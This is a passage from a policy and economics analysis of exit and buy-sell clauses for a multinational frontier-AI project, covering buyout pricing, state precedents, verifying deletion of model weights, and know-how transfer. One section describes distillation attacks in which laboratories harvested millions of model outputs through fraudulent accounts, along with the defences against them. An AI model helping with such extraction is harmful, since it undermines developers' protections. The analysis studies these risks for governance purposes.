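The other members might also decide that the project was not worth $520 billion to them. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028 and the leading training run $6.6 billion. Those figures leave out researchers, failed experiments and the years needed to catch up. Still, members that could start again for a small fraction of the purchase price would have little reason to buy, unless the existing model had a lead they could not quickly match by spending money. Without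 such a lead, they would probably do better to negotiate a payment for leaving and spend it on a project of their own.

### More than two owners

When a company has several owners, a buy-sell clause can apply between two of them at a time. In Valinote's company, a member who no longer wanted to remain alongside another could name a price to that member, who then had 30 days to buy the first member's interest or sell its own. In a joint AI project, the United States could use such a clause against one small state after another. A state with 2% of the project would have to raise $520 billion to buy the American share, or sell its own $20 billion holding at whatever price the United States had named. The small state could in theory trigger the clause itself, but it would risk having to buy the American share.

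The smaller members would therefore need the right to answer as a group. They would also have to agree in advance on how much each would pay and who would run the model, because they would be unlikely to settle both in 30 days. Each would be tempted to let the others pay. A treaty could allow only groups above a certain size to make an offer, but this would stop the United States from buying out members one at a time only if the treaty also required it to make its offer to all of them at once.

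Some members might side with neither group. The treaty could make them sell to the winner, or let them keep their shares under the new majority. These figures for a project worth $1 trillion show that the choice would greatly affect what each side had to pay.

| Buyer | Shares it buys | Cost at full value | Buyer's holding afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The eight other founders' 15% | $150 billion | 67% |
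| United States | Everyone else's 48% | $480 billion | 100% |
| Eight other founders | The American 52% | $520 billion | 67% |
| Eight other founders | Everyone else's 85% | $850 billion | 100% |

If neutral members kept their shares, the United States could reach two-thirds of the equity for $150 billion, while the eight founders would need $520 billion. Letting neutral members stay would thus help the already stronger side, but forcing them to sell would take away their shares because of a dispute between others.

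*The Multi-BMBY Mechanism* (Danino, Koren and Madmon, 2024) proposes a procedure that treats every owner alike. BMBY stands for "buy me out or I will buy you out", another name for the shotgun clause. Each owner states what the whole asset is worth to it, and the highest bidders stay and buy out the rest at a single price.

Suppose four states hold 52%, 20%, 18% and 10% of a project, and bid $1,000 billion, $900 billion, $800 billion and $600 billion respectively for the whole. The rules allow at most three to remain. The third-highest bid sets the price, so the lowest bidder sells its 10% for $80 billion. A random draw then decides whether the third-highest bidder stays. Its chance of staying is 90%, because the top three bidders hold 90% of the shares. With those odds, it does best by bidding what it thinks the project is worth, because it benefits from a low price if it stays and a high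 price if it leaves, and on average the two effects cancel out.

The remaining owners buy in proportion to what they already hold. This keeps their stakes in the same ratio but increases the largest owner's share. The state with 52% would end up with about 58% if three owners stayed and 72% if two did. In MacAskill's project, the United States would reach two-thirds of the equity once members with 22% had sold.

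Danino and colleagues prove that no group of owners can all gain by misstating their valuations. The guarantee does not cover side deals in which one owner compensates another, which governments could easily arrange through trade or defence. Because the procedure also assumes that every owner has enough money, it can identify the states that value the model most but cannot help them pay for it.

### Why one very large share is an obstacle

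Unequal shares cause trouble even among owners with unlimited money. In *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987) asked when co-owners can be sure that an asset will go to whichever of them values it most. They assumed that each owner knows only its own valuation. They also required that no owner be worse off on average than if it had kept its share, and that no outsider add money.

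"Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently" (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) shows that joint owners can often break up in a way that gives the asset to whoever values it most, provided that no single share is too large. An owner that holds everything can only sell, so it has an incentive to exaggerate what the asset is worth to it, and some worthwhile sales then fail. An owner with half does not know whether it will buy or sell, so exaggerating could cost it money. The larger an owner's share, the more it behaves like a pure seller, and the more the others have to pay it to report its value honestly.

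Cramton and colleagues worked out the limits for owners whose valuations are equally likely to fall anywhere in a given range. The figures for nine owners, the number of founders in MacAskill's design, come from applying their formulas.

| Number of owners | Largest workable share with the best procedure | Largest workable share with a simple sealed-bid auction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 57.7% |
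| 9 | 79% | 13% |
| 20 | 82% | 5.5% |
| 200 | 88% | 0.5% |

A 52% share is therefore small enough for the best procedure to work. It is also small enough for a simple auction if the other members bid as one, but far too large if nine states bid separately. A simple auction divides the winning bid equally among the bidders regardless of their shares, so a large owner would refuse to take part.

The best procedure deals with this by having the smaller owners compensate the large one before the bidding. If valuations ranged from nothing to $1 trillion, a single bloc holding 48% would pay the United States $10 billion in advance. Eight separate states holding 6% each would have to pay about $345 billion in total, and losing bidders might have to pay again after the bidding. Cramton and colleagues assume that every owner can afford such payments. They also note that a cartel can exploit the procedure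 by entering only one serious bid, which saves its members the cost of losing bids. The smaller states would thus need to combine to afford a purchase, but doing so would change how the procedure worked.

Outside money could remove the limit on shares. *The Fiscal Limits of Efficient Trade* (Le, Hämäläinen and Barilla, 2026) studies how large a subsidy is needed for a sale to be voluntary and always leave the asset with whoever values it most. With one seller, one buyer and valuations from 0 to 1, a standard scheme can require a subsidy of up to 1. The paper's scheme limits it to 1/4. For an asset worth up to $1 trillion, that is still up to $250 billion, and it is hard to see who would pay that much to help governments end a partnership.

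Le and colleagues rederive an earlier theorem that owners can break up efficiently without any subsidy, whatever their shares, if they commit to the procedure before they learn their own valuations. This is a good argument for settling the exit rules when the treaty is signed. However, the theorem requires every owner's valuation to come from the same range with the same odds, and the United States would expect from the start to get more out of a model than New Zealand would because it has more compute. A state that later found the procedure unfavourable would also have to stick to it.

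Members could settle for less than the best outcome. *Reallocation Mechanisms* (Blumrosen and Dobzinski, 2018) shows that a procedure without a subsidy can secure more than half of the best possible value on average, however unequal the shares. That is a low guarantee for an asset worth hundreds of billions of dollars, although the result might be much better.

### Protections for the poorer owner

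A poorer owner cannot count on a court to correct an unfair clause. In *D'Angelo v. Leone*, a New York court in 2007 upheld a buy-sell clause despite the difference in wealth between the shareholders. They had not negotiated terms to protect the less wealthy one, and the court said it could not "now supply them". Landeo and Spier report that other courts may consider complaints that a rich owner acted in bad faith, but in 2000 an appeal court in Washington state overturned a finding of bad faith against a proposer. A poorer state would be in an even weaker position, since it might have no court to go to.

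More time to pay is the easiest protection to draft. The usual 30 to 60 days would be short for governments that need their parliaments to approve the money, but a longer period would add to the chooser's advantage from waiting. The treaty could reduce this conflict by requiring the chooser to decide early and giving the buyer a long time to pay.

Payment by instalments would reduce the sum due at closing but turn the seller into a lender. If the other members bought out the United States with $52 billion a year for ten years, the United States would have to trust them to keep paying after it had given up the model. The model might be obsolete within two years, leaving the buyers with eight years of payments and little reason to make them. Without a court to enforce the debt, the seller would want security, such as government bonds held by a third country.

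Outside lenders can deter low offers even if nobody borrows from them. A rich owner that names 10 for a share worth 250 is betting that the other owner cannot raise the money. If the other owner can borrow 10, it can buy the rich owner's half at that price. In Canada, the Shotgun Fund specialises in financing owners who face such offers. The threat of borrowing would be weaker if the loan needed were $520 billion, because the United States could estimate from public accounts what its partners were able to borrow, and it would probably hear of so large a loan before they signed it. The members could make the threat credible by arranging a line of credit when they founded the project, but keeping hundreds of billions of dollars available for a dispute that might never happen would be expensive.

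A duty of good faith would be the weakest of these protections unless the treaty defined it precisely. The treaty could, for instance, void any offer below a fixed fraction of an independent valuation. With a floor of 80%, the United States would have to pay at least $384 billion for the other members' 48% of a project valued at $1 trillion, however little those members could borrow. The floor would be only as reliable as the valuation, so the members would still need an appraiser, which the shotgun clause is supposed to make unnecessary.

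### The Black Sea Fleet

The closest case between states is the division of the Soviet Black Sea Fleet, which Russia and Ukraine controlled jointly after the Soviet Union broke up. Its main base was at Sevastopol in Crimea, then part of Ukraine. The two countries had no buy-sell clause. According to a participant's account in *Russia in Global Affairs*, a January 1992 protocol left the transfer of part of the fleet to a later agreement between them.

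*Ukraine, Russia, and the Black Sea Fleet Accords* (Felgenhauer 1999) traces the negotiations that followed. Both governments first claimed the whole fleet. In July 1992 Ukraine rejected Russian offers to split the ships 80 to 20 and then 60 to 40. In August the two presidents, Boris Yeltsin and Leonid Kravchuk, agreed on three years of joint control, with equal authority over appointing top officers. By the following spring, Ukraine's defence ministry was complaining that Russia was spending Ukrainian contributions on its own needs. In June 1993 the presidents agreed to divide the fleet. The Christian Science Monitor's *Russia, Ukraine Agree To Split Black Sea Fleet* reported that this in effect ended the plan for joint control, which was to have lasted until 1995.

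Ukraine was entitled to half the ships but could not pay for the gas it imported from Russia. The presidents met again at Massandra in Crimea on 3 September 1993. Volodymyr Zablotskyi, a Ukrainian naval analyst, describes Russia's position there as an ultimatum to repay the gas debt at once. What the two sides agreed is still unclear. Felgenhauer calls the result vague and short-lived, and Ukraine's former defence minister, Kostyantyn Morozov, later denied any accord beyond a verbal understanding.

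By April 1994 Ukraine owed more than $3.2 billion for oil and gas and had not contributed to the upkeep of the Black Sea Fleet since December. President Kravchuk accepted a plan under which Ukraine would keep the ships it needed and could afford, and sell the rest of its half to Russia. In June 1995 Yeltsin and Kravchuk's successor, Leonid Kuchma, agreed that Russia would end up with 81.7% of the fleet and Ukraine with 18.3%. The sale took nearly two more years, partly because the two countries still disagreed over Sevastopol. Ukraine suggested American mediation in 1995, but Russia showed no interest.

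Under the agreements of May 1997, Russia credited Ukraine with $526 million for the ships and $200 million for the nuclear weapons that Ukraine had given up. It also agreed to pay $97.75 million a year for 20 years to lease the bases. These sums total about $2.7 billion over the life of the lease, and Russia paid them mainly by reducing Ukraine's debt of about $3 billion.

In Hromadske Radio's *Expert* (2024), the Ukrainian security analyst Pavlo Lakiychuk said that Russia had received more than 80% of the fleet as compensation for gas that Ukraine had allegedly used. Felgenhauer's account suggests that Russia may not have used this debt to get the fleet cheaply. The ships were old, and Ukraine could not afford to maintain even a fraction of them, so they were worth less to Ukraine than to Russia. Nobody made a full inventory until late in the talks, and published counts ranged from about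 300 vessels to 635, so it is impossible to say what a fair price would have been. Ukraine also secured Russia's recognition that Crimea and Sevastopol were Ukrainian, which mattered more to it than the ships did.

A shotgun clause would probably have served Ukraine badly when it and Russia divided the Black Sea Fleet. Russia could have named almost any price, because Ukraine could not pay its gas bill, let alone buy the Russian half. Negotiation at least let Ukraine trade ships for debt relief and recognition of its borders. But a settlement took almost five years from the start of joint control, and a delay that long would do more harm to a frontier model than to an ageing fleet.

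Computing power could give the United States leverage over other members, as gas gave Russia leverage over Ukraine. Abecassis and colleagues warn that states that rely on American or Chinese AI could face worse terms or lose access. A member that rented most of its computing power from American companies would have to consider that risk before it refused an American offer. The treaty could guarantee every member's supply of computing power until a buyout was complete, so that the United States could not threaten to cut it off.

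## Handing over weights, data centres and know-how

In an ordinary buyout, the seller gives up the asset, but a state that sold its share of a joint AI project could keep a copy of the model, the data centres on its territory and the engineers who know how to build a successor. The buyer would often get less than it had paid for, and no court could reliably make the seller deliver the rest. Nobody could prove years later that every copy of the weights was gone, so members could reduce the problem by guarding them jointly from the first training run.

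### What a kept copy does to the price

The weights are a file that can be copied at almost no cost, so two states could each have the whole model, but they could not both have exclusive control of it. Exclusive control is therefore what one owner has to buy from the other, and the price in a shotgun clause depends on whether the seller can give it up.

Suppose that exclusive control of a model is worth $500 million, but that a model held by two rivals is worth only $200 million to each. If the seller keeps nothing, the fair price of a half share is $250 million. If both owners expect the seller to keep a full copy, a chooser that buys at price p ends up with $200 million − p, and one that sells ends up with $200 million + p. These amounts are equal only when p is zero, so the fair price is zero. In general, the fair price is half the difference between what the buyer's model is worth after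 the sale and what the seller's copy is worth.

| What the seller keeps | Value of the buyer's model | Value of what the seller keeps | Fair price of a half share | Each owner ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 | 0 | 250 | 250 |
| A weaker model | 400 | 100 | 150 | 250 |
| A full copy | 200 | 200 | 0 | 200 |

A buyer that did not expect the seller to keep a copy would do worse. If it paid 250 for exclusive control and the seller still had the model, the buyer would own something worth 200 and lose 50, while the seller would have 450. An owner that could secretly keep a copy would rather sell than buy at any price above 150. The copy would lose value as newer models overtook it, although the seller could also use it to help build a newer one.

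### Proving that no copy remains

A seller could delete the model's weights in front of inspectors, but the inspectors would only know that it had deleted one copy. Another copy could be on a disk in a safe, using no power and sending no signals. To rule that out, the inspectors would have to search everywhere a disk could be.

Most of the relevant research addresses neighbouring problems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways for states to check each other's AI projects. Scher and Thiergart consider it difficult to monitor every copy of a model in use, because inspectors would have to know about all the computing that runs it. They see more promise in keeping the weights inside a data centre with strong security and monitoring that data centre closely.

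One proposed method limits how much data can leave a group of chips, to stop them from joining a large training run while still letting them answer users in text. The limit would also slow down anyone trying to send the weights out. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, which would take more than 11 days to transfer at one megabyte a second. An insider who could plug in a disk could copy the weights much faster.

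Sealed hardware might stop the insider. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved, without showing either side the other's secrets. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-funded state, and that most of the methods they survey need years of development. Even a perfect system could not find a copy made before monitoring began, so the members would need it in place before they trained their first model.

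Another route is to encrypt the weights and erase them by destroying the key. *MemTrust* (2026), a design for storing what AI systems remember about their users, does this with a separate key for each item. *MemTrust* notes that this is almost instantaneous and works even on storage that nobody can overwrite. Destroying the key to a shared model would make every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including copies the inspectors had never found. But a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so anyone who had saved the decrypted weights or copied the key would still have a working model.

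Mathematical proofs can confirm some facts about a model without revealing its weights. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes how a developer could use such a proof to show that it had removed a person's data from a model. The paper also notes that the method does not confirm that the developer then offers users the corrected model. A buyer would have the same problem, because a proof about one file does not cover a second file held elsewhere.

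The buyer could monitor the seller's chips instead of searching for a secret copy of the weights. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) bases its proposed treaty on this approach, because AI chips are expensive and specialised and frontier development needs thousands of them. Monitoring would make it hard for the seller to serve millions of users with a secret copy or to train a large successor from it, but it would do much less to stop an intelligence agency from running the copy on a few machines. The seller would also have to accept inspectors in its data centres after leaving the project, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification can leak sensitive information.

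### Learning from the old model's answers

A seller that deleted every copy of the model could still keep much of its capability through distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own models, but it also works on other developers' models. Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It warned that competitors can acquire powerful capabilities this way in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them independently.

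In September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a similar accusation against six Chinese companies. According to their joint advisory (2026), distillation significantly shortens the time these companies need to train a frontier model and lowers their cost of training it. Anthropic and the agencies both have an interest in keeping Chinese companies away from American models, so they may overstate how much the technique contributed.

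A member of a joint project would find distillation easier than those companies did. They needed thousands of false accounts, averaging about 670 exchanges each, whereas a co-owner could query the model openly. It could save the answers for a year before the sale and start training its own model on them the day after. Anthropic wrote in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that, on early evidence, new methods had reduced the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Such defences would help against a former member that tried to keep using the model in secret, but they could not recover answers it had saved while it was still an owner.

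The treaty could forbid a seller to train on saved answers, but the buyer would struggle to prove a breach. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) examines how to remove particular training data from a model. If the model was trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting the weights in many small steps, its outputs cannot show that the data are gone, because an edited model can pass every output test while the information survives in its earlier layers. The experiments did not include language models, but the finding suggests that questioning a seller's new model would not prove that it retained nothing from the old one. The buyer would need the seller's training records, which a state might refuse to hand over for a military model.

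### Data centres stay where they are

Chips and buildings are easier to check than files. Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors could begin visiting data centres immediately, counting the chips and setting up cameras to make sure none leave. A buyer could use the same methods to confirm that a seller had shipped the chips it owed. But the host government would have to admit the inspectors and allow the chips to leave the country.

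If the United States bought out the other members of MacAskill's project, half of the computing power would still be in countries such as Germany and Japan, whose governments control the police, the electricity supply and the export permits. The United States could ship the chips home if it had enough power and space for them. It could also rent the sites, but the sellers would then be its landlords. The simplest arrangement might be for each state to keep the data centres on its own territory, with a matching reduction in the price.

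That reduction would be large if the other founders bought out the United States. Half of the project's computing power is on American territory, so part of their $520 billion would pay for machines they might never control. If each side kept its own machines, the buyers would have the model but only half the computing power to run it and train a successor.

### Shutdown switches and divided weights

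In MacAskill's design for Forethought, the shutdown switches and the divided weights protect members that would be outvoted. A small founder might be able to shut down the machines, and any four founders could block decryption of the weights, because it needs six of the nine.

A completed buyout would have to remove these protections, because the buyer would be unlikely to pay full price for data centres that a former owner could switch off, or for a model that it could not open without the seller's consent. Members that had kept their shares would also lose much of their protection and face the danger of sole control, since a majority owner with its own switches and its own key could ignore them.

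The division of the weights would favour some buyers over others. If the United States were buying, it would hold one part and need five more, so four founders could hold up the sale by withholding theirs. They could also destroy their parts, leaving only five and making every encrypted copy useless. If the eight other founders were buying, their own eight parts would be enough without the American one.

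This gives sellers useful security until they are paid. The members could ask a neutral country to hold both the payment and the sellers' parts, and to release them together. The buyer would then encrypt the weights again with a new key and replace the switches. However, the parts are files too, so the sellers could have copied them. After an American buyout, any six of the eight former founders could combine their old parts and open an old encrypted copy of the weights, if one of them had kept it.

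### Know-how

The people who know how to train the next model may be worth more than the current model's weights. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Algorithmic progress means better training methods, which get more out of the same chips.

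Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports some of Kaplan's figures. Three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan uses these figures to illustrate the possible gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model attempts tasks and learns from feedback. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than its o3 model at the first stage, but o3 scored 149 on the index and GPT-4.5 only 137. The tests were not fully comparable, so the exact gaps matter less than the pattern. A buyer that had acquired Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without anyone who knew the later training methods, might have been unable to produce Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

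Developers guard these methods closely. Anthropic has not published which new algorithms each Claude model used or how much each contributed, as the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times noted in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). Anthropic also removed details from METR's assessment to avoid helping its competitors. A buyer could demand the code and the records of past experiments, but much of the knowledge would be in the heads of the staff, and the seller could not transfer them along with its shares.

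Fleischer and Schneider warn that when an ordinary company uses a buy-sell clause, the consequences can be dire for the remaining owner if the one who leaves has the know-how. In MacAskill's project, a contractor such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would develop the models. If the other founders bought out the United States, an American contractor and its engineers would remain under American law, and the United States could forbid them to work for the new owners. The United States could also lose staff. MacAskill thinks other governments could threaten during negotiations to ban their citizens from working on American AI projects, and they could carry out that threat after a sale.

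A state that left with the right engineers might not need many chips to compete. MacAskill's draft treaty allows countries outside the project to train models with up to 10^27 operations, but most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier, needed fewer than 10^26. A former member could therefore use ten times as much computing as those models needed to train a rival and still comply with the treaty. The project would have to keep lowering the limit as methods improved. Anthropic has already recommended that regulators cut their threshold for large developers, currently 10^26 operations in California, to a tenth of its current level.

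Know-how is worth less to a state with little compute, though. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help more in large training runs than in small ones. In his invented example, one method improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. Engineers from a frontier laboratory might therefore achieve much less in New Zealand than they did in the United States.

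The weights may also come to hold some of the know-how as models learn to do AI research. Claude already helps Anthropic's engineers write code, run experiments and train models, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes on more of the research into algorithms. A buyer whose model could do this research would depend less on the staff, but any copy the seller had kept would be more dangerous.

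The treaty could stop a seller from starting a rival project for some years, much as a non-compete clause bound Siemens after it left the reactor builder Areva NP. That might delay a competitor, but it would not bring the engineers to the buyer.

### What a court can do between companies

A company whose partner refuses to complete a buyout can go to court. American courts can order the partner to complete it, as in *Decker v. Decker*, or penalise the refusal, as with the 10% reduction in *Eureka VIII v. Niagara Falls Holdings*. A 10% cut in the $520 billion price of the American share would be $52 billion. But a lower price hurts a seller only if the sale goes ahead, and a state that held the data centres could refuse to hand them over.

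The clause also has to be valid. Fleischer and Schneider set out the French and German tests as they stood in 2012. In a case before the Paris Court of Appeal, a shareholder argued that a buy-sell clause was really an expulsion clause, which would have been invalid because it was not in the company's articles of association. The court rejected this in 2006 because the owners had freely agreed to the procedure and leaving under it was not a punishment.

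German law protects a partner's right to leave a partnership. Most German lawyers thought that a shotgun clause respects this right because either partner can trigger it. The clause must also comply with public policy, and it could fail that test if one partner was unable from the start to pay for the other's share. That partner would live under a constant threat of losing the business, which German courts have compared to the sword of Damocles. The Nuremberg court later took a similar view. Smaller members of an AI project could make the same argument against the United States, but only if the treaty gave them a tribunal that applied such a rule.

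Courts can also deal with abuse. In the English case *T-Mobile (UK) v. Bluebottle Investments* (2003), the judge held that a party could not misuse an exit clause. Fleischer and Schneider think that German courts might disregard a deadlock that a richer partner had deliberately caused. In *Johnson v. Buck* (1976), a Texas court cancelled a sale after one partner had offered less than the market value, knowing that the other could not afford to buy, and had given inaccurate information about the business. If a court cancelled the sale of a model, the seller would get the file back, as it would a building, but the temporary owner could have copied the file or learned from the model's answers.

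A state that refused to hand over data centres on its own territory would be much harder to compel. Even if it had accepted a tribunal's authority beforehand, nobody could enforce the judgment there against its will. Courts in other countries might also refuse to seize its property abroad, because state immunity protects much of what a government owns.

### Iran's share of Eurodif

Iran found that a share can be worth little when another state has the plant. In 1973 it joined France, Belgium, Italy and Spain in Eurodif, a company that would enrich uranium in France for nuclear reactors. Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* reports that in 1974 Iran lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion to build the plant, which entitled it to buy 10% of the output, and that in 1977 it paid $180 million for future enrichment. After the 1979 revolution, the new government cancelled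 the agreement and stopped paying. Iran demanded its loan back, while France wanted payment for the services Iran had ordered and then cancelled.

French companies tried to seize the loan repayments due to Iran. In *Iran v Société Eurodif*, the Paris Court of Appeal lifted the seizure in April 1982 on grounds of state immunity. The loan had paid for a commercial plant, but once repaid, the money would become public funds of the Iranian state. According to *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif*, the Court of Cassation, the highest French court for such cases, then allowed an appeal by Eurodif and its shareholder Sofidif, the second appeal over whether a French court could freeze money in France.

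The governments had to settle the rest themselves. Iran's parliament approved international arbitration in May 1987 (MEES's *Financial and Banking News*, 1987), under an agreement in which France also repaid $330 million. A final settlement came only at the end of 1991, 12 years after the break. Iran received $1.6 billion in total for its loan and interest, a return of roughly 3% a year, less than dollar inflation over the period.

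Iran still had an indirect 10% stake in Eurodif. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) confirmed that Iran's atomic energy organisation owned 40% of Sofidif, which owned 25% of Eurodif. *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*, an earlier document published by the Federation of American Scientists, contains the same percentages. But under the 1991 agreements, the stake gave Iran no access to technology and no right to enriched uranium. When Iran asked for deliveries under the original contract, France refused, saying the contract had expired in 1990. By 2007 France was also withholding Iran's dividend because a United Nations resolution had frozen the atomic energy organisation's funds.

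Iran had cancelled first and was under Western sanctions by the time it asked for the uranium, so Eurodif does not prove that hosts usually cheat their partners. But the plant was in France and operated under French law alone, so Iran could not have got uranium without French consent even if its claim had been sound. It eventually recovered money but never received any fuel. A state with a share in a foreign data centre would be in a similar position, and a delay of 12 years would leave it with a claim to a model that nobody used any more.

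At Eurodif, only the host had access to the technology. Urenco, the other multinational enrichment company, avoided some of this inequality. It operates under an international agreement between Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. The members of an AI project could likewise agree on access and exit rights by treaty, but they would still need a way to put pressure on a host that broke it, and only some would have one. MacAskill suggests that countries in the chip supply chain could threaten to withhold the machines that make advanced chips. The Netherlands could use that threat against a host that refused to complete a sale, but New Zealand has no comparable leverage.

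## Harm to the state that sells and to states outside the deal

A state that sold its share of a frontier model might have a great deal to fear afterwards, unlike someone who sells half of a restaurant, because the buyer could use the model against it. One owner could therefore gain by triggering a buy-sell clause even when the two owners together would do better to stay in deadlock, and states outside the project could lose with no say in the price. The seller could ask for promises of restraint, but it could do little to enforce them after the sale. If AI turns out to matter no more than other important technologies, the danger is smaller and the clause works much as it does between companies.

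### A clause that produces a sole owner

MacAskill's design for Forethought is partly meant to prevent the outcome that a buy-sell clause produces, which is control by a single country. His concern is that a country with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could establish a world dictatorship. He prefers a coalition of democracies to a single democracy because each member would fear losing its power to the others and would therefore insist on checks.

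In his view, most of the benefit of an international project comes from its monopoly on developing AGI and from the limits it places on the leading country's ability to slide into dictatorship. An American buyout could preserve the monopoly but remove the limits. Former members that wanted to remain in good standing would still be barred from training their own frontier models, so the United States would have no competition from them and no partners to restrain it. If the treaty lifted that restriction, former members could start rival projects, ending the monopoly too.

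MacAskill accepts that shared control could be bureaucratic and let the project fall behind its competitors. If a less careful rival were about to overtake a deadlocked project, its members might reasonably prefer a single owner who could make decisions. But a shotgun clause would choose that owner by price, and a state might offer a high price because it expected to gain power over the others.

### When the seller fears the buyer

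Economists use the term "externality" for a gain or loss that a sale causes to someone other than the buyer. In an example with invented numbers, states A and B each own half of a model under a shotgun clause. The model is worth 200 to each of them while they are deadlocked. Sole control would be worth 600 to A and 400 to B. The externality is that B would lose 300 if A had sole control, and A would lose 150 if B had it. Both can afford to buy.

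Suppose A names a price p for a half share. If B buys, it ends up with 400 − p. If B sells, it receives p but loses 300, so it ends up with p − 300. The two amounts are equal when p is (400 + 300)/2, or 350, and B sells at any price above that. A therefore names 351 and ends up with 249, while B ends up with 51. Their total falls from 400 to 300, yet A gains 49 by triggering the clause. If B did not lose the 300 by selling, it would sell for 201, and the total would rise to 600.

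The outcome depends on how much B would lose, as the table shows. A names whichever price suits it best.

| B's loss if A has sole control | Price A names | Who buys | A ends with | B ends with | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock continues | – | – | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| 0 | 201 | A | 399 | 201 | 600 |
| 30 | 216 | A | 384 | 186 | 570 |
| 100 | 251 | A | 349 | 151 | 500 |
| 300 | 351 | A | 249 | 51 | 300 |
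| 500 | 449 | B | 299 | −49 | 250 |

A gains from triggering the clause however much B stands to lose, but the two states together gain only if B's loss is below 200. If the loss is 500, A does better to sell than to buy. A names a price of 449, and B pays more than the model is worth to it in order to keep the model away from A.

B could also trigger the clause. If it named 374, A would buy, and B would end up with 374 minus its loss. B would prefer this to deadlock if its loss were below 174. With a loss of 300, B would end up with only 74, so it would rather stay in deadlock. But if B expected A to trigger the clause, it would do better to go first, because it would end up with 74 instead of 51. Fear that the other state will go first could therefore start a race to end a partnership that the two states together would have done better to keep.

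A Texas shoot-out gives the same result when B's loss is 300, because B would bid no more than 350 and A could win with 351. It treats B better when B's loss is 500, because A would bid no more than 375, so B could buy for 376 and keep 24.

Even when neither partner has reason to fear harm from the other, a buy-sell clause may break up a partnership that should continue. *Partnership Dissolution, Complementarity, and Investment Incentives* (2004) models partners who join forces because their skills complement each other. The clause can lead such partners to separate too often and invest too little in the business.

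### What the clause still guarantees

Without externalities, a chooser that holds a half share and values sole control at v is guaranteed at least v/2, whatever price p the proposer names. If the chooser would also lose h when the other side had sole control, it picks the larger of v − p from buying and p − h from selling. The worst price for it is (v + h)/2, which leaves it with (v − h)/2. In the illustration, B's guarantee falls from 200 to 50. If h is larger than v, the guarantee is negative, and the chooser may end up worse off than if the model had never existed.

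Small owners have even less protection. By the same reasoning, a chooser that holds a fraction s of the shares is guaranteed sv − (1 − s)h. In MacAskill's project, the members other than the United States hold 48%, so acting together they would have a positive guarantee if their loss was below about 92% of what sole control was worth to them. A state with 2% would have a negative guarantee if its loss was more than about 2% of what sole control was worth to it. New Zealand could therefore get no useful protection from the clause even if it feared an American monopoly only mildly.

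### Selling something that the buyers fear

Fear also changes what a seller can earn. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) models one seller offering one object to several possible buyers. Each buyer puts a value on owning the object and, if another buyer gets it, suffers a loss that depends on which buyer that is. A buyer suffers this loss even if it stays out of the sale.

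The sale takes place in three steps:

1. The seller announces the rules and commits to following them.
2. Each buyer decides whether to take part. One that stays away pays nothing.
3. If everyone takes part, the seller carries out its preferred plan. If exactly one buyer has stayed away, the seller gives the object to whichever participant the absent buyer fears most.

That threat makes each buyer willing to pay up to the value of the worst harm it fears in order to take part. A buyer that gets the object pays that amount plus its valuation of the object, and any other buyer pays that amount minus the harm it actually suffers.

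Suppose X values the object at 100 and would lose 120 if Y had it, while Y values it at 80 and would lose 150 if X had it.

| What the seller does | X pays | Y pays | Seller receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells to X | 220 | 0 | 220 |
| Sells to Y | 0 | 230 | 230 |
| Sells to nobody | 120 | 150 | 270 |

The seller earns most by keeping the object and charging both buyers for not selling it. Jehiel and colleagues prove that this is the seller's best plan whenever each buyer, by owning the object, would harm the others by more than the object is worth to that buyer. Keeping the object is also the best outcome for all parties combined, but X and Y have paid 270 to prevent a sale.

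A state that could trigger a buy-sell clause would be in a similar position to this seller. In the illustration with A and B, when B's loss is 300, A gains 49 by buying B out, and B ends up 149 worse off than in deadlock. B would pay A up to 149 not to trigger the clause, unless B could trigger it first, and A should accept any amount above 49. The clause could therefore transfer money from the state with more to fear to the state with less, even if nobody ever used it.

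The buyers in this example know everything about one another. Jehiel and colleagues also consider buyers that each keep secret how much they value the object and how much harm they would do with it. If there are two buyers, and both amounts are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the seller does best to charge each buyer at least 0.375, even one with no chance of winning. It should sell only to a buyer that values the object above 0.75, compared with 0.5 if no buyer feared harm from another. No buyer has a reason to tell the truth about the harm it would cause, so the seller has to rely on the average harm and sometimes sells to a buyer that does more harm than good. A tribunal that tried to account for harm in a buyout would have the same difficulty, because a state planning to misuse a model would not tell the tribunal.

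### Three or more bidders

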